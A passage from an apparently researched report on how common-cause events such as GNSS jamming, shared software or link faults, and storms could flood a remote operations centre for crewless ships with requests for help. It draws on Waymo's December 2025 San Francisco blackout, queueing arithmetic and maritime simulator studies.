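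MSCIO advised ships to consider traditional, non-electronic means of navigation. An officer on the bridge can do this by taking compass bearings of the coast. On a crewless ship, software would have to get equivalent information from radar and cameras. If it couldn't, an operator ashore would have to do the work, one ship at a time.

The concern in the Baltic is persistent interference across a busy sea. In a January 2026 letter quoted by gCaptain, coastal states wrote that disturbances originating in Russia were making shipping less safe and that "all vessels are at risk". Polish researchers found a shift from spoofing to jamming near Kaliningrad, heise online reports. By the reasoning above, that shift should mean more requests arriving together and fewer ships sailing on unaware.

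Land-based monitoring may give a centre less warning of interference than expected. The company GPSPATRON measured interference aboard a vessel sailing out of Gdańsk between 23 June and 14 October. GPS World reports that the company found more complex and intense interference than an earlier study had detected with a fixed sensor on the coast. A centre that relied on coastal sensors could therefore learn of an episode from its own ships' requests for assistance.

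Local authorities add to the workload. In the version of the states' letter on the website of Germany's transport ministry (BMV), vessels must communicate clearly with maritime authorities, including traffic services. If a ship has no crew, someone at the centre has to answer the authorities' calls. One event could bring calls about several ships, including some that never requested assistance.

#### Accidents and their causes

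Analysts have linked interference to several accidents involving crewed ships, but the links vary in strength. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. The day before, according to gCaptain, vessels in the area had reported several hours of interference to UKMTO, the British military's shipping liaison office. Pole Star Global, a tracking firm, found evidence that false signals had entered the ship's navigation system (spoofing). According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the operator had not publicly confirmed this as the cause. The ship's track and evidence from other ships nearby make spoofing a plausible explanation.

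The evidence is weaker for the collision between the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* off Khor Fakkan, United Arab Emirates, on 17 June 2025. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* shows sustained interference with *Front Eagle* before the collision. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* adds that interference was active in the area at the time and that *Front Eagle* turned quickly and sharply to the right just before impact. These reports establish that the ship had suffered interference, but not that it caused the turn, because interference was so common in those waters that almost any accident there would have followed some.

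In the Baltic, the bulk carrier *Meghna Princess* struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga on 29 December 2024. Bangladeshi press reports, citing a merchant officers' association, said that jamming had sent it off course (The Maritime Executive, 2025). The ship's recorded track shows signs of spoofing. None of these attributions comes from an official accident investigation. The *Meshka* report, which is from an official investigation, attributes a grounding in the same period to missing charts and poor teamwork on the bridge.

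Interference has affected thousands of ships but is suspected in only a handful of accidents, which suggests that crews usually cope. This is mildly reassuring about the hazard of interference, but much less so about the workload ashore. Crews cope because each ship has an officer who can look out of the window. An autonomous fleet would have to replace many of those officers at once, either with better sensors or with a few people at the centre.

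### Shared software and link faults

Ships with the same navigation system are likely to run identical copies of its program, so a programming error on one ship is probably on all of them. A backup computer running the same program doesn't help, because it has the same error. Spare pumps are different because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. IMO recognises the problem in principle and asks for backup systems that keep a ship working when a design is faulty as well as when a part fails.

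An error in every ship's copy of the software makes the ships fail together only if something triggers it on all of them at about the same time, such as an overnight update, a security certificate that expires at midnight, or the loss of a shared server. Without a common trigger, each ship runs into the error when it meets the situation that exposes it, and the centre receives a series of similar requests over weeks or months. Those requests are a useful warning if somebody notices that they are alike.

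The same is true when the software works as specified but is not good enough for the conditions. Neurohr and colleagues point to a standard for automated cars that treats such shortcomings separately from failures, and consider the idea relevant to ships. For example, a camera system that cannot recognise one type of fishing buoy has this weakness on every ship that uses it. Such a weakness would cause a surge only if many of the ships reached the same fishing ground together, or if an outside event put them all in the same unfamiliar situation, as a power cut did to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco.

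The clearest example of a common trigger comes from ordinary computers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows machines running its software, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The share was far higher among machines that ran CrowdStrike's software and received the update, which is the relevant comparison for a fleet in which every ship runs the same program. Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, and many needed a person to restart them by hand, which nobody would be aboard a crewless ship to do.

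A failure of the communication link unfolds differently. On 24 July 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, went down for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software services that run the core of the network. The satellites had not broken, and a second Starlink antenna would not have helped a customer.

Neither company says in its account of the outage how many ships were affected, so these events are evidence that many users can lose a service together, but not that ships got into danger. A crewed ship can sail for hours without the internet, so an outage of this length would mostly have been an inconvenience. But every autonomous ship that depended on Starlink alone would have lost contact with the centre at the same moment.

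In such an outage the centre receives no requests. Its screens show the ships as missing, and operators can't tell which of them are in trouble. When the link returns, all the ships reconnect within a short time, and they may send two and a half hours of alerts along with reports that they have entered their fallback states. IMO asks for a scheme that gives important data priority when communication capacity falls, which should help in the first minutes after reconnection.

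In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) of the Dutch maritime institute MARIN identified 11 main areas of risk for inland vessels steered from shore. They call a total failure of the data connection a critical concern, and conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Losing the link is a more immediate danger for these vessels than for a ship that navigates by itself, because they depend on continuous steering from shore. But an autonomous ship that has just asked for help is in much the same situation, because it needs the link at that moment.

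The MASS Code would have ships keep their full connection after any single failure. How much this achieves depends on what counts as a single failure. A ship with two antennas on one satellite network would stay connected if one antenna broke, but not if the whole network stopped, as Starlink did.

The shared fault can also be at the centre itself. A power failure or a bad update there would leave all its ships without help, including those with nothing wrong aboard. IMO asks that the failure and recovery of a centre should not put any ship in an unsafe state. Under the Code, there should be a way to isolate a centre if an intruder compromises its security. Its ships should then enter a fallback state unless a separate control location can take over. This is sensible, but it means one security breach could stop a whole fleet within minutes. A second centre, if there is one, would have to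 take over all the ships at the same time.

### When causes combine

The combination with the best evidence is interference in a crowded strait. A ship that loses its position in a traffic lane may be a few hundred metres from the next ship, so it has less time to respond than it would in open water. The interference also corrupts the AIS positions of the vessels around it, so an operator who opens the request sees an unreliable picture of the traffic. The operator is therefore likely to take longer to assume control when less time is available. Stopping, an obvious fallback in open water, is a poor one in a traffic lane.

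Hormuz in 2026 fits this description only in part, because traffic collapsed soon after the interference began. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) gives missile and drone strikes as the main reason for the collapse. Insurance Journal describes groups of vessels in the Gulf of Oman that were possibly waiting for tensions to ease, and JMIC still reported congested anchorages across the region in September. In these waiting areas, a centre could have had many of its ships close together within range of the same jammer. The 2025 episode is closer to the description, since Freight News reports that ships were again entering the Gulf through the strait while interference was increasing.

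The war also shows why planners should not treat congestion and satellite interference as independent. A conflict can cause both in the same week, and it may damage communications as well. If a strait is congested 10% of the time and suffers interference 5% of the time, multiplying the odds gives an overlap of 0.5% of the time, but the real figure could be several times higher.

Other combinations are easy to imagine, but there is less evidence for them. A storm can close a port and weaken satellite links while ships wait together outside. A software fault can occur while a fleet is already dealing with bad weather, usually by coincidence, though heavy seas might also trigger the fault. Fallback states could also lead to more requests. If five ships stop in a traffic lane because of one fault, they become obstacles to ships without the fault, and some of those will ask for help too.

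### How the causes compare

A shared software fault would probably cause the fastest and widest surge, but its effect on ships is almost entirely inferred. Interference is the best-documented cause, with counts in the thousands, and it arrives fast enough to overwhelm a centre whose ships are close together. Storms affect many ships, but centres have time to prepare for them. There is less time to prepare in a strait, though any one fleet normally has only a few ships there at once. The table's row on crewed ships describes recorded events, and the other rows are estimates for an autonomous fleet.

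| | Storm | Crowded strait | GNSS interference | Shared software or link fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened to crewed ships** | *Spirit of Discovery* lost propulsion; over 100 injured | *Meshka* grounded as the warning from shore arrived | 2,694 vessels affected in eight days near Hormuz; several suspected accidents | Starlink and CrowdStrike failures hit many users together; effects on ships unclear |
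| **Warning** | Days | Known from the route; minutes for each encounter | Little or none at first; the area then becomes known | Usually none |
| **Arrival of requests** | Over hours, or within minutes of a new forecast | Singly or in short strings | Within minutes under jamming; late or never under spoofing | Within minutes, or all together when a link returns |
| **Share of fleet** | Ships in one sea area | A few ships, unless the fleet works in the strait | Ships in one area, possibly all of those at one anchorage | Up to the whole fleet |
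| **Duration** | Hours to days | Length of the passage | Hours per episode; months of recurrence | Hours for a link; longer if ships need repair by hand |
| **Effect on safe options** | Can remove propulsion and make anchoring unsafe | Little room to stop | Makes holding position and anchoring less reliable | Can disable the fallback software itself |
| **Effect on the centre** | Weaker links; power loss if the storm is local | None directly | False positions on its displays | Can cut off or disable the centre |

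## A real surge: Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars there. So many of them requested help at about the same time that the company's remote staff fell behind. Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

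Waymo's remote staff do less than a ship's remote operator would. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistance agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A car sends a query, an agent answers, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer. This is passive supervision, and most requests resemble a ship's query about an object it cannot classify.

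Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then take turns to cross. But sometimes the software sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo adopted this check out of caution when its service was new, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout. The check had worked well in smaller outages.

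### From noon to nightfall

In a January filing to one of its state regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that traffic signals began going dark at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back, but only because its own facilities were losing power. At about 4 pm its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running, according to the newspaper's account, reprinted in Mass Transit as *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

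At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. The sun set around the same time, but Waymo has not said whether darkness made its cars less certain. The company suspended the service at 5:55 pm, told cars to park or return to their depots, and resumed it the next day.

In the city's account, the trouble started earlier. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. From about 3 pm, emergency dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.

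At 5:32 pm there was a fire near Grant Avenue, in Chinatown. The city immediately sent robotaxi companies an electronic message telling them to avoid the area, and repeated it five minutes later. A Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher was on hold with the hotline at 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same street.

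Suspending the service did not clear the roads at once. The city received more reports between 6 and 8 pm than at any other time, and Mawakana texted Lurie at 8:24 pm that every location was clear. Some of the stopped cars had probably been waiting since before the suspension. Others may have stopped on the way back to their depots, since they still had to cross dark junctions.

The transport agency counted 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one robotaxi. In seven, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures too low, because staff dealing with the emergency had little time to write reports.

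Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person spent 53 minutes on the line. Emergency calls that day were already about 40% above average. Waymo later blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests from its cars, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March 2026 city hearing. A smaller version of the problem had occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

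### Counting cars, stops and staff

Waymo's lawyer told a judge on 9 January that the number of stopped cars was confidential (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of just under two per car.

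Both SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) say that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if there were only 829 cars. They appear to have counted stops as cars. Waymo points out that the total number of stops includes some caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so not every stop came from an unanswered request. The total also excludes waits shorter than two minutes, even though 90 seconds is a long time for a car to be stopped in a junction.

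More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

The figures that would matter most to a remote operations centre are still missing: how many requests the cars sent, how long each waited for an answer, and how many agents were on duty. The nearest staffing figure is from 17 February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. About half were in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a specially trained American team within the 70 coordinates with police and arranges towing, so fewer than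 70 people, perhaps far fewer, could help with a blocked ambulance.

With these numbers, a shortage of agents does not fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings fell within the two busiest hours and every car asked for confirmation each time, the cars would have made about 1,750 requests an hour. At one minute each, those requests would have occupied about 29 agents. But Waymo says its cars asked only occasionally, so these checks should have occupied far fewer.

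Each check may have taken much longer than a minute, or most of the agents may have been busy with cars in other cities. Jammed streets may also have produced many requests unrelated to signals. The estimate is crude, and the staffing figure is from two months later, but it suggests that the number of agents was only part of the problem.

### Whose failure was it?

Waymo attributes the surge to a cautious rule and an outage of unusual scale. This is probably true but incomplete. A check that added almost no work on an ordinary day would barely have shown in the average workload, and the company had little reason to revisit it as the fleet grew. It is less convincing that nobody could have expected an outage of that scale. "California loses power all the time," the robotics researcher Missy Cummings said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

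Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing assistance at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The city's timeline supports him. Firefighters had to move a car about two and a half hours before requests overwhelmed the agents, and dispatchers were calling the hotline two hours before. An earlier suspension would also have been easier, because the cars were still crossing dark junctions without much help.

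Waymo's representatives defended the delay at the March hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They said that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had proved too optimistic, and that Waymo had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Those are fair reasons for not stopping everything at 2:20 pm, but Waymo could have refused new bookings while letting passengers finish their trips. That would have steadily reduced the number of cars exposed.

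Koopman's distinction between software and management is also less clear than it sounds, because Waymo's engineers determined how much work the agents would face when they decided when a car should ask for confirmation. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without the check. Whether that would have been safe depends on how often agents tell a car not to go, a figure Waymo has not published. If they almost never do, the check mostly added delay.

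The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A cannot move until car B does, answering A's request first achieves nothing, and A may have to ask again. An agent who sees one car at a time cannot tell that B has to move first. Smith also speculates that the industry has poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests once they exceed what the staff can handle. Delays could then be much longer than a staff shortage alone would cause. The rough estimate of the agents' workload is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

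Some experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between cars and agents. This is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Waymo later described a backlog of requests, and a car without a connection cannot send one. A weak signal might still have slowed some answers.

### What changed afterwards

By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner. It had also built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars with this information need less confirmation at each junction.

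The regional marking matters more than the alert because it prevents much of the burst, whereas the alert only tells people that one has begun. However, the marking works only for blackouts. If another unfamiliar situation affected hundreds of cars, Waymo would discover the need for a similar remedy only if the situation triggered some other check.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a form of triage. It gave no number for the extra staff. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing.

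California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the other agency that licenses robotaxis, updated its rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also order companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The 30-second limit would have greatly helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it covers phone calls, not requests from cars. A company could meet it by moving agents from helping cars to answering phones. An order to clear an area could itself cause a burst of requests if the streets are jammed and every car has to find a way out at once.

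San Francisco wants the Public Utilities Commission to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings and Koopman similarly argued that companies should have to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

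### Later stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The suspected cause was in Baidu's own system, so this outage was closer than the San Francisco blackout to the shared software fault that could stop a fleet of ships. One passenger said he was stuck on a ring road for nearly two hours with trucks passing on both sides, and a video he supplied shows the car's help line repeatedly disconnecting him (City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Police reported no injuries.

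Waymo had trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July, when traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of its cars. Some ran out of battery while idling and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Without the long wait, those cars could have driven away by themselves once the road cleared.

Heavy rain then flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The published accounts describe a much smaller disruption than in December, as one would expect with fewer cars exposed. However,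 the flood was an easier test because Waymo had days of warning, while the blackout came without any.

### How far the comparison with ships holds

A harmless check could cause a burst of requests from ships in almost the same way. A ship's navigation system might ask an operator to confirm its radar position whenever satellite positioning fails. With one ship and an occasional fault, this is sensible and takes little time. But if jamming affects an anchorage where ten of one company's ships are waiting, the same rule produces ten requests within minutes. A centre can look for such rules in advance by listing every situation in which its ships ask a person to confirm something, then estimating how many ships could be in each situation at once.

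Smith's point about cars blocking one another also applies to ships that are close together, but hardly at all in open ocean. Centres for autonomous ships would also get calls from outsiders during a surge. If the same people answer coastal authorities and help the ships, those calls will go unanswered when they matter. A centre should probably keep at least one qualified person on the phone who does not take requests from ships.

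The San Francisco blackout also gives some reason to doubt that a large shared pool of operators is enough. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time, so about two-thirds of the fleet never entered the outage area, and its agents served every city from the same pool. These conditions favoured pooling, because the outage reached only part of the fleet, but the agents still fell behind. Waymo has not said how many agents it could switch to San Francisco. A ship operator would need to know how many of its own staff it could reassign in a surge.

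Regulators treat a two-minute stop by a robotaxi as worth recording because a car stopped in a junction is immediately in the way. A ship in open water can often wait far longer, so a backlog like the one in San Francisco might cause no harm in mid-ocean. But a ship's request will usually take longer to handle than a robotaxi's request for help at a junction, because the operator may have to take control of the ship.

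Stopping is a much weaker fallback for a ship than for a car, because a stopped ship drifts. Firefighters who found a stopped car in the way could move it, but nobody near a crewless ship can easily climb aboard and steer. Waymo's 62 retrievals took roadside crews and tow trucks, which a city has in large numbers, whereas tugs are scarcer and may be hours away.

The weather also did little to impair the cars. It rained heavily during the outage, but the roads stayed passable and the cars' sensors and brakes kept working. The blackout made it harder for the cars to determine what to do, but they could still do it. A storm at sea can make that decision harder for a ship and also leave it unable to act. The November flood is a better comparison in this respect. Waymo's response of keeping cars off the road would work only for ships still in port.

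Fleet size is the hardest difference to allow for. No company has anything like 829 crewless cargo ships, so a surge at sea would involve far fewer requests, and staff might have time to talk through each one. An operator with 30 ships will also have much less experience to learn from before its first surge. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026, and the company had already been through smaller blackouts with no sign of trouble.

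## How a burst of requests becomes a queue

Without Waymo's figures for requests and staffing, nobody outside the company can work out how its backlog grew. The calculation is possible for the 30-ship example, in which 18 ships request help at once, each request takes an operator 20 minutes, and five operators are on duty. Thirteen ships have to wait, three of them for an hour. The staffing formula that call centres use implies that hardly any of these ships will ever wait.

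### What a call centre would calculate

The Erlang C formula, named after A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new caller finds every operator busy and has to wait. It works for any service where callers queue for a group of interchangeable staff. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to people who assist driverless cars remotely.

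Its main input is the load, A, which is the number of requests that arrive in an hour divided by the number one operator can finish in an hour. The 30 ships send 1.25 requests an hour and an operator can finish three, so A is 0.417, the average number of busy operators. With c operators on duty:

**Chance of waiting = B / (F + B)**

**F = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)!**

**B = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A)**

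The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The terms in F are the relative weights of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c − 1 requests in hand, which leaves at least one operator free. B is the combined weight of all the cases in which every operator is busy. The fraction is therefore the share of time when no operator is free. If requests arrive at random, it is also the share of requests that have to wait.

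For five operators, F is 1.517 and B is 0.000114, so about 1 request in 13,000 has to wait. At 30 requests a day, that is about one every 15 months. A request that has to wait does so for just over four minutes on average, which is the handling time divided by c − A.

A manager who trusted these figures would probably cut staff, because the formula still predicts that three operators would answer 99% of requests immediately. But if the 18-ship burst arrived, the last ship would wait 100 minutes instead of 60.

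### Why the formula fails here

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, and a common-cause event breaks this assumption completely.

The formula also describes a steady state, the long-run condition in which operators can keep up with the work and the probability of finding them busy no longer changes. The service is not in a steady state during the burst, because eighteen requests bring six hours of work and five operators can do only five hours of it in the first hour. With that hour's figures, A is 6, so c − A is negative and the formula's result is meaningless.

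Averaging the burst over the 50 days produces a valid answer, but one that is too low by a factor of more than 100. The predicted chance of waiting rises only from about 1 in 13,300 to 1 in 12,600, whereas the true figure is about 1 in 116. This error occurs even though the request rate and handling time are both correct.

Nearly all the waiting in the example comes from the rare burst. Over 50 days, independent requests produce an average of 0.11 waits and the burst produces 13, which is more than 99% of the total. Added up across all ships, the waiting time is about half a minute for independent requests and eight hours for the burst. Even if the burst came once in ten years instead of once in 50 days, it would still cause about 60% of all waits and 93% of the time that ships spend waiting.

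Daw and colleagues prove that when requests arrive in large batches, the queue comes to resemble the water behind a dam, which rises suddenly in a storm and then drains no faster than the outlet allows. Their staffing method depends on the ratio of operators to batch size, which is 5 to 18 in the example. They also caution that a bell curve may be a poor guide to the queue's highest levels when batches arrive infrequently.

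Some of the most encouraging staffing estimates for driverless cars assume that requests arrive independently. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, reconstructed a day of traffic at 1,097 motorway merging points in three Californian counties. They found that overseeing the merges remotely would take over 99% fewer supervisors than putting one in every car. To estimate staffing beyond that day, they used a model closely related to Erlang C that also assumes independent requests.

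Hickert and colleagues chose an ordinary Wednesday, 1 August 2018, and left days with unusual travel demand to future work. The estimate is reasonable for routine merging, because merges on different motorways are mostly independent. It is not a suitable basis for staffing a centre on a day when one fault affects the whole fleet.

Goodall's figures for self-driving cars show how far a surge in requests can exceed the staffing needed for average demand. If every car in the United States drove itself, asked for help once every 397 hours and needed five minutes each time, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency lockdown stopped their automated systems and they all needed remote drivers at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles in Boston for every operator in the country.

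### How long the last ship waits

The arithmetic of a burst needs no probability. Suppose k ships request help at the same moment, c operators are free, and each request takes a time s. The operators take the first c requests, finish them together, and take the next c. The number of rounds is k/c, rounded up to a whole number, and the last ship waits through every round except its own:

**Longest wait = (⌈k/c⌉ − 1) × s**

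The half-brackets mean "round up". Five operators handle 18 requests in four rounds, of five, five, five and three ships, so the last three ships wait 60 minutes. Six operators need three rounds, and the longest wait is 40 minutes. MUNIN's staffing plan includes a relief operator, who could be the sixth if free when the burst arrives.

The longest wait falls in steps as operators are added. A seventh or eighth operator would leave it at 40 minutes, because 18 requests would still take three rounds, although fewer ships would be in the last one. A ninth operator would reduce it to 20 minutes.

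All this assumes that any operator can help any ship. Suppose instead that each of the five operators has six ships and cannot pass them on, perhaps because colleagues lack the right qualification or their workstations cannot connect to those ships. If the 18 ships belong to three operators, each operator must handle six requests one after another, and the last ship in each queue waits 100 minutes. The other two operators are idle throughout, although the centre has the same staff and the same number of ships per operator as before.

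A shared facility can be a worse bottleneck than a shortage of people. If all 18 ships need precise steering from MUNIN's single situation room, the last one waits five hours and 40 minutes. Similarly, if one captain is master of all 18 ships and takes five minutes to check each new voyage plan, the last plan waits 85 minutes, however many operators are free.

| How the centre handles 18 requests of 20 minutes each | Ships that wait | Average wait across all 18 | Longest wait |
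|---|---|---|---|
| Six operators who can help any ship | 12 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Five operators who can help any ship | 13 | 27 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Three operators with six ships each, no sharing | 15 | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| One situation room | 17 | 170 minutes | 340 minutes |

Ships outside the burst can also have to wait. With five operators, nobody is free for the first hour. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of the other 12 ships sends an unrelated request in that time, and that request may be more urgent than any in the burst.

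How quickly requests arrive matters as much as how many there are. If the same 18 requests came evenly over an hour, one every three minutes and 20 seconds, five operators would nearly keep up, and the longest wait would be ten minutes.

The formula for the longest wait is only a guide, because real requests don't all take the same time. In the Erlang C model, most are fairly short and a few are very long. If handling times vary in that way around the same 20-minute average, the last ship waits 52 minutes on average, but more than an hour in about a quarter of bursts. A centre that compares the 60-minute figure with how long its ships can safely wait should leave some margin.

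Waiting can also create more work. Telephone callers who cannot get through dial again, which adds to the congestion. Similarly, a waiting ship might drift towards shallow water and send a second, different request. If three of the 13 waiting ships did so and each new request took another 20 minutes, there would be 21 requests in five rounds, and the longest wait would rise to 80 minutes. A centre can avoid some of this by combining repeated alerts from one ship into a single case, but operators must still deal with any problem that has become harder during the wait.

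### Does handling time stay the same under pressure?

Every wait in the table is proportional to the 20-minute handling time. If operators under pressure took 30 minutes per request, the longest wait with five operators would rise from 60 minutes to 90.

Handling time could also fall during a burst. When 18 ships have the same fault, an operator who has diagnosed the first will probably recognise it on the second. If the first five requests took 20 minutes each and the rest took five minutes each, the last ship would wait only 30 minutes. Simulator studies give some indication of which is more likely, although most measured how well people cope with several ships, not how long each request takes.

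#### MUNIN's pressure test

MUNIN's two planned rounds of simulator tests in Warnemünde, Germany, mostly examined how an operator would deal with a single problem on one ship. The project then added a third round, at Chalmers University in Sweden on 19–21 May 2015, to test the claim that one operator could monitor six ships with adequate control, awareness and workload even if two events happened at the same time.

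In this pressure test, each ship had a dashboard with coloured flags. A yellow flag meant a problem that was not critical but that the operator should check, and a red flag called for immediate action. There were six scenarios:

| Scenario | Ships with alerts, out of six | Yellow flags | Red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Several | None |
| 2 | 2 | Several | None |
| 3 | 1 | None | Several |
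| 4 | 2 | None | Several |
| 5 | 1 | Several | Several |
| 6 | 2 | Several | Several |

The alerts included false alarms, deviations from the route and unidentified objects. Participants also did routine office work as a distraction task, such as answering radio calls from shore. They had to decide what to deal with first while keeping all six ships safe.

MacKinnon and colleagues report in section 4.1 that the participants generally did well. They used their experience as navigators to set priorities and keep the situation manageable, and they quickly became familiar with the system. But simultaneous events demanded more of their attention. Concentration scored highest of the ten aspects of the situation that they rated.

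The formal verdict on the claim about six ships and two events was "Inconclusive due to limited data analysis (provisionally not declined)", meaning that the tests had not disproved it. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that operators might still be overloaded in more complex events. They call for further tests of strain, bottlenecks and "cognitive tunnelling", in which a person fixes on one problem and misses others. They also note that some of the software was unfinished. They report ratings and interview comments, but no handling times that a planner could use in a queue calculation.

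Even in the hardest scenario, only two of the six ships had alerts. That is about half the load in the 30-ship example, where the burst gives each operator an average of 3.6 requests at once. The pressure test fairly represented a bad hour with two unrelated problems, but not a common-cause event.

The situation room may also need more than 20 minutes per ship. MUNIN separately tested a system for precise steering from shore and rejected the claim that operators could use it to manoeuvre safely, efficiently and exactly. MacKinnon and colleagues attribute the result to unfamiliarity with the ship's handling and the software's limited functions. Training might fix much of this, but until it does, 340 minutes seems an optimistic estimate of the wait for the last of 18 ships.

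#### Three ships and 20 seconds

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 participants, some navigators and some video gamers, supervised either one or three simulated vessels. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over.

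Veitch and colleagues also varied the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), the length of passive monitoring beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), and whether participants had a decision support system. Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds than with 60, and without decision support. Longer monitoring made them bored but had only minor effects on performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

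The 20-second window was probably demanding even with one vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Less time and more ships each made performance worse, which matters because a surge could leave an operator with little time for the later ships in the queue.

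The experiment offers only thin evidence on whether the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, because five factors with two settings each make 32 possible combinations, and there were only 32 participants. The experiment's two critical events also came one after the other, so it measured the effect of having other ships to watch, not the effect of several ships calling at once.

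Two other maritime simulator studies also found that supervising more ships increases workload. Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, found a higher workload with three ships than with one. For the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) had 13 people monitor one, three or six ships in a simulator at MARIN. Those with more ships reported a higher workload and felt less aware of what was going on. Most of the increase came between one ship and three, with little further change at six.

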